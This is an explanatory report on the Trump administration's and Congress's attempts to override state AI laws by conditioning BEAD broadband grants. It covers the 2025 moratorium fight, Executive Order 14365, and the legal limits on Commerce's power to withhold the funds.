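# The US Commerce Department and the Attempt to Override State AI Laws through Broadband Funding

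## How broadband money became a lever on state AI laws

In 2025 the United States had no general federal law on artificial intelligence, and state legislatures were writing most of the country's AI rules. First members of Congress and then the White House tried to stop them by putting federal broadband grants at risk. The grants come from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Under this $42.45 billion program, the Department of Commerce gives money to the states, which pay internet providers to build networks in places without good service. The first attempt was a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. President Donald Trump revived the idea on December 11, 2025, in Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He instructed the Secretary of Commerce to identify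 states with "onerous" AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny them the BEAD money left over after network construction.

Although BEAD was not designed with AI in mind, its leftover money became useful as leverage over state AI laws because it suddenly amounted to about half the program's funding, and because Commerce had not yet told the states how they could spend it.

### The state laws in dispute

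The state laws at issue vary widely. Some govern automated decisions about people, in hiring or lending for instance, and try to prevent what Colorado's statute calls "algorithmic discrimination". California and a few other states require developers of the most capable "frontier" models to publish how they manage severe risks. Other laws regulate chatbots, for instance by requiring them to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and many cover deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people. POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*, from a broadband consultant's blog, sorts most of the existing laws into two types, bans on using AI to defraud people and privacy protections. In December 2025 the blog cited a law firm's map showing that more than half the states already had some AI regulation and only three had neither a law nor a pending bill. The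 word "onerous" could therefore cover laws in a handful of states or in most of the country, depending on how broadly it is read.

### Preemption and funding conditions

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides a state law, so that the state can no longer enforce it. The Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, and an agency can sometimes do the same by rule if Congress has given it that power. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, because it is an instruction from the president to federal officials. POTs and PANs overstated the effect of the December 2025 order by describing it as giving the federal government "sole authority" over AI, since every state AI law already in force remained in force immediately after the signing.

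A funding condition is a term that a state must accept in order to receive federal money. A state can keep a law that conflicts with the condition, but it loses the money. The best-known American case is the drinking age. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold part of the federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had set its drinking age at 21.

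A funding condition has a fairly clear appeal for an administration without an AI statute. It needs no new Senate vote, at least if existing law already gives the agency room for it, and no judge has to strike down a state law. States feel the pressure as soon as their budget offices see money at risk, possibly long before a court decides whether the condition is lawful. But Congress itself wrote the highway condition, while the BEAD statute has no clause about AI, and whether Commerce may add such a condition is contested. The pressure is also indirect. As POTs and PANs points out, the state broadband offices that want the money cannot repeal an AI law, which only the legislature can do.

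Commerce had used BEAD against state law once before the order. Roth (2025), in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at the Hudson Institute*, announced on October 28 that any state taking BEAD money must exempt BEAD providers from price regulation and net neutrality rules. The exemption would cover a provider's whole territory in the state, including areas where it had no BEAD grant, for as long as its BEAD project ran. Roth argued that such laws drain money from rural projects and make providers more likely to default. She also relied on the BEAD statute's language on rates, although the sentence her agency had quoted in June restrains the agency and its head and does not mention the states. Whether or not it was lawful, the condition concerned the companies receiving the grants and the service they sell, which ties it more closely to the program's purpose than a condition about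 chatbots or hiring software.

### NTIA and the path of the money

Roth heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD and advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. As its head, Roth is Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Communications and Information and works under the Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The BEAD statute gives nearly all its powers to the Assistant Secretary by title, which is why Trump's order directs the Secretary to act "through" that official.

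Congress created BEAD in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 15, 2021. The act let NTIA keep up to 2 percent of the program's $42.45 billion, or $849 million, for administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). That leaves about $41.6 billion for 56 recipients, all called "states" here: the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories.

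The U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment* sets out the formula for each state's share. Every state starts with $100 million, except for four small territories, which split $100 million among them. A tenth of the appropriation, about $4.2 billion, goes out according to each state's share of the country's unserved locations in high-cost areas. The rest, about $32 billion, goes out according to each state's share of all unserved locations. A location, meaning a home or business, is unserved if it cannot get reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. A state's other policies do not affect its share. On June 30, 2023, NTIA notified the states of their allocations. According to the Congressional Research Service, Texas got the most, $3.3 billion, and the U.S. Virgin Islands got the least, $27.1 million.

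A state must complete several steps to receive its full allocation. It first files a letter of intent, after which it may receive up to $5 million for planning. It then files an initial proposal that lists the eligible locations and explains how it will run a competition among internet providers. NTIA must decide whether the proposed spending fits the permitted uses, is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the act. If NTIA approves the proposal, at least 20 percent of the allocation becomes available. Local governments, nonprofits and providers may then challenge the list of locations. After that, the state chooses the winning providers and files a final proposal. NTIA judges it by the same tests, and the rest of the allocation becomes available once it is approved.

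The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, must also give its approval, and the state must sign an award agreement, before the state can pay providers. Providers ordinarily have four years to build and must find at least a quarter of the cost from other sources, with or without the state's help. The process is slow. NTIA had approved every initial proposal by November 2024 and announced in December that it had obligated, or formally committed, the whole $42.45 billion, but the Congressional Research Service reports that no BEAD money had gone to construction projects by August 2025. California was still waiting for NIST's approval in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

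### What a state may do with the remainder

Congress expected that some states would have money left after paying for networks. Besides construction, the U.S. Code lists these uses:

- connecting community institutions, such as schools, libraries and clinics, that lack gigabit service;
- collecting data, mapping coverage and planning;
- wiring apartment buildings and installing Wi-Fi in them, or providing cheaper service there, with priority for buildings where many households are unserved or poor;
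- programs that help people get online, including affordable devices;
- any other use that the Assistant Secretary finds necessary to the program's goals.

Money spent this way is commonly called non-deployment funds, although connecting a library involves some deployment. The last item gives NTIA considerable discretion. For example, the agency's page *Broadband Equity, Access, And Deployment (BEAD) Program* lists workforce training as an eligible use. In *The $21 Billion Question*, an analysis from the Advanced Communications Law and Policy Institute at New York Law School, Santorelli and Karras (2025) read the clause as allowing NTIA to add uses to the list but not to remove them.

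If a state fails to use its full allocation by the deadline, the statute provides that the Assistant Secretary "shall reallocate" the unused amount to other states with approved final proposals, under the same formula based on unserved locations. A state's lost remainder might therefore go to other states, and this provision makes no exception for AI policy either.

### The Benefit of the Bargain rewrite

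Under the Biden administration NTIA had told states to favor fiber-optic cable, which is fast and durable but expensive to run to remote houses. It had also added requirements on labor practices, climate resilience and prices for low-income customers. Lutnick announced a review in March 2025, and on June 6 the agency replaced much of the rulebook. In its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), NTIA promised taxpayers the "Benefit of the Bargain", which became the name of the reform.

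The main change was to how states chose between bids. Fiber lost its preference, and any technology could now compete for priority treatment if it delivered 100 megabits per second down and 20 up with a delay of no more than 100 milliseconds, and if the network could easily be made faster over time. States had to choose the combination of qualifying bids that cost the program least. They could consider speed of construction and technical quality only when a rival bid's cost per location was within 15 percent of the lowest. NTIA also reserved the right to reject any project it thought too expensive, and cited as a warning Nevada's plan, which had 24 project areas costing $100,000 or more per location.

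All states had to run at least one new round of bidding under these rules and file within 90 days. NTIA had already approved final proposals from Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada, but it withdrew those approvals. It cited a federal grant regulation that is part of every BEAD award and said the plans no longer served the program's goals or the agency's priorities. Commerce was thus willing to change the terms of money it had formally committed six months before anyone asked it to add a term about AI.

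Costs fell substantially. Broadband Breakfast's *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend* (2026) gives the mix of technologies across 3.79 million locations: 62.9 percent fiber, 21.9 percent satellite, 13.3 percent fixed wireless and 1.9 percent cable. Satellite service needs no trench to each house, and in the states' draft plans SpaceX and Amazon were to receive about $1 billion combined for more than a fifth of the locations. NTIA reduced spending further during its reviews. Santorelli and Karras describe price caps for certain locations and found that Montana cut its planned awards by $95 million before filing.

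A short section of the June notice contributed as much to the later dispute as the bidding rules did. NTIA used it to withdraw approval of every non-deployment activity that states had planned, put the whole category "under review" and promise guidance later. States therefore could not spend the remainder, even as it grew.

The rewrite also has a legal weakness. On December 16, 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the notice was a rule and that NTIA should have submitted it to Congress before it could take effect (*U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*, Congressional Record, 2025). Commerce had not given GAO a substantive answer on the law. NTIA continued to approve plans under the notice.

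### How much was left

Estimates of the unspent money rose as state plans came in, which explains most of the disagreement between sources. In September 2025 officials were citing at least $13 billion, according to StateScoop's *NTIA approves final BEAD proposals from 18 states and territories*. On October 23 Santorelli and Karras added up the published plans of 49 states and three territories and found $20.4 billion unspent. They projected a total of $21.6 billion if the missing plans followed the same pattern. Five days later Roth gave a more cautious figure of "at least $18 billion". By November 18, with 53 of the 56 plans in, NTIA (2025) put the figure at "at least $21 billion", and the agency has used $21 billion since. NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved*, from February 9, 2026, repeated the number and described it as roughly half the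 program. Writers who say $20 billion are usually rounding down or relying on the October count.

Under the approved plans, slightly more would remain. On August 28, 2026, after NTIA had cleared the last of them, Broadband Breakfast put planned construction spending at $18.19 billion. Subtracting that and the 2 percent that states may spend on administration from the $41.6 billion available to them leaves about $22.5 billion, or 53 percent of the original appropriation.

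NTIA calls the money "savings" and credits all of it to the rewrite. That probably gives the rewrite too much credit, since the states had NTIA-approved non-deployment plans before June 2025 and so expected to have money left over. The amount is hard to estimate. Santorelli and Karras recall that their institute's projections in June 2025 ranged from $3 billion to $33 billion. The word "savings" also made some lawmakers fear that the money would go back to the Treasury. Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee in February 2026 that Commerce would spend the money as the law provides.

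Not all of the remaining money will be available for non-deployment uses. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reports that NTIA announced another round of construction grants on September 3, 2026, for unserved locations that the first round had missed, and that states received tentative lists of those locations in early November. In Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), Santorelli estimated that up to a million locations might qualify, at a cost of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave roughly $13 billion to $17 billion. The cost may be lower, because an NTIA slide deck gave a tentative count of only about 477,000 locations. Trump's order requires Commerce to deny states with listed laws only their non-deployment funds, so spending on the new construction round reduces the amount Commerce can withhold on that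 ground.

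## The 2025 moratorium in Congress and its defeat

The moratorium began in May 2025 as a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no connection to broadband. House Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that carried much of Trump's domestic program, and Senate Republicans rewrote it four times in June. Every version would have stopped states and their local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Legislatures could still have passed such laws. The versions differed on nearly everything else:

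| Version | Length of pause | What a state could lose | State laws exempted | Work for Commerce or NTIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House, May 22 | 10 years | No grant money | Laws with criminal penalties; laws that ease AI deployment; general laws that treat AI like comparable technology | None in enforcing the ban |
| Senate Commerce Committee, June 5 | 10 years | All BEAD money | Laws that ease AI deployment; generally applicable laws | Give out $500 million for AI infrastructure; collect certifications; withhold or take back grants |
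| Revision of June 25 | 10 years | $500 million or all BEAD money (disputed) | Much the same | The same, plus negotiating bulk-purchase contracts for AI infrastructure |
| Revision of June 27 | 10 years | A share of the $500 million, and existing grants if the state had taken a share | Much the same | The same |
| Cruz-Blackburn compromise, June 29 | 5 years | As on June 27 | The same, with child safety, publicity rights and some other subjects named, subject to a test of burden | The same |

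"Automated decision system" was the broadest of the terms. The Senate texts defined it as any process derived from AI, statistical modeling or data analytics that materially influences or replaces a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. A credit score calculated with ordinary statistics would fit this definition.

### From a ban to a funding condition

The House passed its version by 215 votes to 214. Shortly before the vote, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, Republicans limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and added the exemption for criminal penalties. The ban would have preempted state laws directly. The same section gave Commerce $500 million to replace its own old computer systems and use AI itself, according to Government Executive's *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI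 at Commerce* (2025).

A direct ban was unlikely to survive in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. They were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule restricts what a reconciliation bill may contain. A senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the federal budget, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy aim, and saving the provision then takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply. A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. A condition on a grant has a better chance because the rule allows a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, as Arnold and Bullock (2025) explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

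Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore attached the moratorium to BEAD. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints his text of June 5. The text added $500 million to BEAD, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and barred NTIA from obligating any of the program's money to a state that broke the moratorium. NTIA had already obligated the original $42.45 billion, so that bar alone would have had little effect on existing grants, but another clause let NTIA "deobligate", or take back, money it had awarded to a state that was not complying. Cruz's summary, which the news report *States that regulate AI will be cut out of $42B broadband fund* quotes, said the bill "forbids states collecting BEAD money" from imposing European-style regulation.

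His text went further than that, because the moratorium clause did not mention BEAD money, as the Center for American Progress pointed out in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*. The clause forbade states to enforce their AI laws, so a state could not have escaped it by declining the grant. The center is a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, but its reading fits the words of the bill, and it meant that Cruz still had a Byrd rule problem. The center also predicted, wrongly, that even a true funding condition would probably break the rule. Cruz rewrote the provision and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", and the parliamentarian had approved it by June 23, Axios (2025) reported.

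### $500 million or $42 billion

Cruz published the revised text on June 25 with a one-page explanation, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. In it, he promised that a state would have to pause its AI laws "if - and only if" it chose to take some of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text still held the full $42 billion "hostage".

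Cruz's reading depended on when NTIA obligated BEAD money. The pause applied only to states that had BEAD money obligated to them on or after the day the bill became law, and by then NTIA would have only the new $500 million left to obligate. Cruz's office said the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

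Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, relied on these features of the same text:

- The bar on funding covered all amounts available to carry out "this section", and the section in question is the entire BEAD statute.
- It applied to money obligated for the expenditures of "any other subgrantee", a term that includes internet providers. States had not yet committed construction money to providers, so most of the $42.45 billion still had to pass through that step.
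- Every state had to certify in its BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause, even if it wanted none of the new money.
- NTIA could take back a noncompliant state's grant. If it then obligated the same money again, it would be making a new obligation, to which the pause would apply.

Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million BEAD allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah could not have paid its providers until it certified that it had stopped enforcing that law.

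Cruz had a fair answer to the take-back argument. A state that had received no new obligation was not subject to the pause and could not violate it, so NTIA would have needed some other reason to take back its money first. His answer to the rest was less convincing. Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, pointed out in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025) that the agency adds terms when it approves states' spending plans and could have made the pause one of them. She added that anyone who wanted to condition only the new $500 million could easily have cited the subsection that appropriated it. Arnold and Bullock thought a court would most likely apply the pause to the whole $42.45 billion.

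The parliamentarian apparently had doubts too. Bloomberg reported on June 26 that she had advised Cruz to rewrite the text, according to the same think tank's update to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The next day's version removed nearly all the wording the think tank had criticized, and the parliamentarian approved it. The think tank still worried about the phrase "in addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated", but that phrase is weak evidence for Cantwell's reading because it distinguishes the new money from the old.

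Part of the risk to existing grants remained in the compromise, which *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, sets out in full. If a state accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause, NTIA could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and this was not limited to the new money. *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Neenan, 2025) reports that Cruz's office acknowledged that states could lose existing BEAD funds in this case. This would have been a bad deal for most states, because the $475 million left after $25 million for the bulk-purchase contracts came to about $8.5 million per state on average, while the average BEAD allocation was about $740 million. The Texas Tribune (2025) noted that Cruz's own state had just adopted a broad AI law that would probably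 cost it its share of the new fund.

States that wanted to keep their AI laws could therefore have refused the new money, unless Commerce found a way to make them take it. Cantwell expected Commerce to do so. She argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that Commerce Secretary Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless it included the new money. No clause expressly gave him this power, but Commerce had withdrawn three approved plans earlier that month. Lutnick had also praised the bill for creating "a single national standard for AI", which a voluntary program of this size could hardly have done.

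Arnold and Bullock raised another problem, which Cruz never fixed. The pause was worded as a prohibition, and courts have allowed companies to sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company might have asked a court to stop a participating state from enforcing its law, even if NTIA chose not to act. Arnold and Bullock argued that allowing such suits breached the Byrd rule, because a right for outsiders to sue is not a necessary term of a grant.

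### Who supported the moratorium, and who opposed it

Supporters of the moratorium mainly argued that following different rules in each state was costly, especially for small companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects endorsements from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Innovators Network, which represents startups. None of the statements in it estimates the cost. Large technology companies had also pushed for the ban. There were fewer state laws than some supporters implied. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* of "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up across the nation", but most of these were only proposals. *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful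 Bill'*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, which was sympathetic to supporters, counts nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration.

Cruz also defended the moratorium on national security grounds, arguing that the country leading in AI would shape the world order and that the United States could lose its lead to China if states regulated too heavily. In his one-page explanation, he did not name any state law that had slowed an American developer.

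Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Many of them were defending their own power to legislate, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected on similar grounds. Others worried about particular harms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes child-safety groups on chatbots and social media, and the American Civil Liberties Union on discrimination in housing, credit and jobs. Cantwell warned that the moratorium's broad definitions would even cover old consumer laws, such as Arkansas's 1981 restrictions on automatic telephone dialing.

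The bill would have suspended these laws without putting federal rules in their place. Supporters such as the Consumer Technology Association said the pause would give Congress time to write national rules. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, doubted that Congress would write them. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate on July 1, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

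### The compromise and its collapse

Blackburn wanted to protect laws on children's safety and performers' rights. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation. Axios (2025) reported that she first privately circulated a proposal for a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause and a list of protected subjects, including child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice. States could enforce general laws on these subjects as long as the laws dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

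Opponents immediately objected to this last phrase. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that it would probably defeat the purpose of the list, because a law like the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI companies and so burdens them disproportionately. They also pointed to a comma that seemed to apply the test to every item on the list. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI regulation as general law. The text helped states somewhat by allowing for what a law reasonably needs to achieve its broader purpose. But Arnold and Bullock were probably right that companies would have challenged nearly every such law in court.

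Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but it lasted only about a day. Blackburn withdrew from it on the night of June 30, saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025) reports. The Senate never voted on the compromise.

### The vote of July 1

Blackburn then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Republican Susan Collins of Maine and Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts cosponsored the amendment. Early on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on the bill, the Senate adopted it 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. The amendment also eliminated the new $500 million, as Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) notes. The bill Trump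 signed on July 4 contained no version of the moratorium.

The count greatly exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Once Blackburn changed sides, the moratorium's remaining supporters had little to gain from voting for a measure that was about to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. He told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. That can't be checked, but the real division was probably close. Andrews counts four Republican senators who had spoken against the provision from the beginning of the Senate debate. If those four alone had joined all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, the vote would have been 51 to 49.

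Even some of the amendment's sponsors accepted the idea of national rules. Blackburn said states should keep their powers "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. After the vote, Cantwell said senators could now work on a federal framework for AI.

### The defense bill

After the vote, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that "we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end". In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add preemption to the defense authorization bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Trump publicly called for a single federal AI standard, either in that bill or in a separate one.

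The defense bill was not a reconciliation bill, so the Byrd rule did not apply and the sponsors had no procedural need to tie preemption to BEAD. But they needed 60 votes in the Senate, which required Democratic support. Democrats, state officials and some Republicans objected again. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for preemption, and negotiators left it out of the final text, which they released on December 7. Trump signed his executive order four days later.

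## The December 2025 order and Commerce's power to carry it out

A draft of the order leaked about three weeks before Trump signed it, and the signed version was nearly the same in substance, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025). The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has nine sections, with Commerce's main tasks in sections 4 and 5(a).

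### Naming the laws

Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. He had to consult four White House officials: the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (then David Sacks), the president's assistants for economic policy and for science and technology, and the White House counsel. He did not have to consult the states or invite public comment. The order also includes no procedure for a state to contest being listed in the evaluation or to be removed from it after amending its law.

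The evaluation must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the policy in section 2, as well as laws that the Justice Department should consider challenging. Trump did not define "onerous". The policy itself is a single sentence in favor of "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and almost any regulation imposes some burden. Whatever else it covers, the evaluation must identify:

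- laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs";
- laws that may force AI developers, or businesses that use AI, to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

The second item could cover the frontier-model laws of California and New York. But a disclosure law does not violate the First Amendment just because it compels a company to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require factual, uncontroversial statements in lawyers' advertisements, and courts have since upheld many other business disclosures on that basis. The leaked draft had attacked California's law by name, but the White House removed that passage before Trump signed the order. Bullock saw the removal as a small concession that lowered the chance of the law being listed from "virtually certain" to "merely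 probable".

The order does not state that every law of these two kinds is onerous, and section 5(a) penalizes only states with "onerous" laws. So Commerce could apparently name a disclosure law, or refer it to the Justice Department, without putting the state's broadband money at risk.

### Taking away the money

By the same March deadline, the Secretary, acting through Roth, had to issue a policy notice on who could receive the money "saved" by the Benefit of the Bargain. The notice had to make states with laws listed as onerous ineligible for non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also had to describe how fragmented state AI regulation threatens BEAD networks, the AI applications that need them and the goal of universal service, so Trump gave NTIA its conclusion before the agency had studied the question. Commerce missed the deadline. Broadband Breakfast's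 *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* reports that NTIA's September 2026 notice on the new construction round left other uses of the money to later guidance.

As written, Section 5(a) of the order would deny a state all its non-deployment funds if it had even one onerous law, however minor. Section 5(b), which covers other federal grants, is more flexible. It tells every agency to review its discretionary grants, which are those not awarded by a statutory formula, and decide whether it can withhold them from states with conflicting AI laws. A state could keep such a law and still qualify if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. Section 5(a) does not mention this option, although NTIA might add it.

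Section 5(b) could involve far more money than BEAD. Bullock puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. But the section requires only a review, and whether an agency can add an AI condition depends on the statute that authorizes each grant.

### What has to wait for Commerce

Some parts of the order cannot work until Commerce publishes its list, while others can go ahead without it:

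| Section | Task | Deadline | Does it need the list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The Attorney General creates the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | No |
| 4 | Commerce publishes the evaluation | March 11, 2026 | The evaluation contains the list |
| 5(a) | Commerce, through NTIA, issues the policy notice | March 11, 2026 | Yes, to determine which states lose money |
| 5(b) | All agencies review their discretionary grants | None | No, though a listed law counts against a state |
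| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | Must begin within 90 days of the list's publication | Yes |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission issues a policy statement on laws that alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | No |
| 8 | White House advisers draft legislation to preempt state AI laws | None | No |

A late list also delays the FCC, whose 90 days do not start until Commerce publishes the list. The Task Force can sue over any state AI law the Attorney General considers unlawful, whether or not Commerce has referred it.

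The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and state governments' own purchase and use of AI drew much press attention, but they appear only in section 8, where they limit what the White House may propose to Congress. They do not restrict Commerce's list, so Commerce could name a law protecting children from chatbots and NTIA could withhold money because of it. Bullock notes that some conservative commentators still expect agencies to leave child-safety laws alone. This seems likely for the most popular ones, because the 2025 moratorium collapsed partly over child safety. But he points out that the category has no clear boundary, and that states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as protections for children.

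### Colorado as an example

Colorado is the only state the order names. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Both also had to keep extensive records, and businesses using the systems had to assess the systems' effects.

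Trump wrote in the order that this law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. He left out the word "unlawful", which comes just before that phrase in the statute. Bullock, who thinks the law was bad, argues that the omission undermines Trump's claim, because the law could require a false output only if some other valid law already did.

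Trump's complaint has some merit, however. Under some older civil rights laws, a hiring test can be illegal if it screens out more people from one group and the employer cannot justify it, even if the test measures something real. A company worried about being sued under these laws might adjust an accurate model. But this pressure comes mainly from the older laws, and changing how a score affects hiring does not make the model's output false.

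Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. The state had postponed it to June 30, 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Federal pressure was at most one reason for the change. Polis, a Democrat, had disliked the law enough to support federal preemption, and legislators had been trying to revise it since 2024, according to *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (CBS News, 2026).

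Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The law applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" important decisions about people. Its main requirements, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), are that businesses tell people about the technology, explain unfavorable decisions, let people correct their data and provide meaningful human review. Legislators broadened the law in one respect by removing exemptions for some federally regulated companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

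Commerce would now struggle to argue that Colorado's law alters truthful outputs. It could still object to the required notices and explanations, or call the law onerous. NTIA allocated Colorado $826.5 million of BEAD money in 2023. If the state's construction awards use about half of that, as is typical nationally, roughly $400 million would still be at risk, minus whatever the new construction round uses. This is only a rough estimate, because the remainder varies widely between states.

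### The authority to publish a list

For the evaluation, the order cites 47 U.S.C. 902(b), which lists NTIA's functions. Most concern radio frequencies, satellites and telecommunications policy, and none mentions AI. The closest is the power to study "the convergence of computer and communications technology", but the list is explicitly not exhaustive.

A president can ask a cabinet secretary for an opinion on state laws, and the opinion alone takes nothing from a state. But Section 902(b) doesn't give Commerce the power to withhold a grant, so the funding condition needs another legal basis.

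### The authority to withhold BEAD money

The order relies on subsections (e) and (f) of the BEAD statute, 47 U.S.C. 1702. Subsection (e) sets the tests NTIA applies to a state's spending plan, including the public interest, and subsection (f) lists the permitted uses. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, reconstructs the administration's theory from these provisions. Under this theory, BEAD's purposes include making its networks useful, and AI applications increase demand for fast connections. A state law that burdens AI would therefore reduce the value of the networks, so NTIA could consider it when judging the public interest.

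McGrail, a former Commerce adviser who now works for an AI safety advocacy group, thinks the theory fails. His main objection is that under subsection (e), NTIA judges "the use of funds proposed", not the state's other laws. A plan to buy laptops for rural libraries doesn't change if the state regulates hiring software. He adds that the theory has no obvious limit, because under that theory NTIA could equally withhold money from states that regulate cryptocurrency, which also needs the internet.

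The administration's best reply is that "public interest" is a broad term and Congress left the judgment to NTIA. The agency has already used BEAD against state law, through the exemption for internet providers that Roth announced in October 2025. The exemption is now "Condition 50" of the award terms and covers even laws that a state passes later. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that California would have to accept the condition for 14 years to receive $1.42 billion. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that NTIA did not change its position after the state's utility regulator wrote to it about the conditions.

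But an agency's use of a power does not prove that it has that power. NTIA's past statements also weaken its case. In June 2025 it justified rewriting the program by criticizing the Biden administration's "burdensome and non-statutory requirements", and a condition on AI policy would be another requirement that does not appear in the statute.

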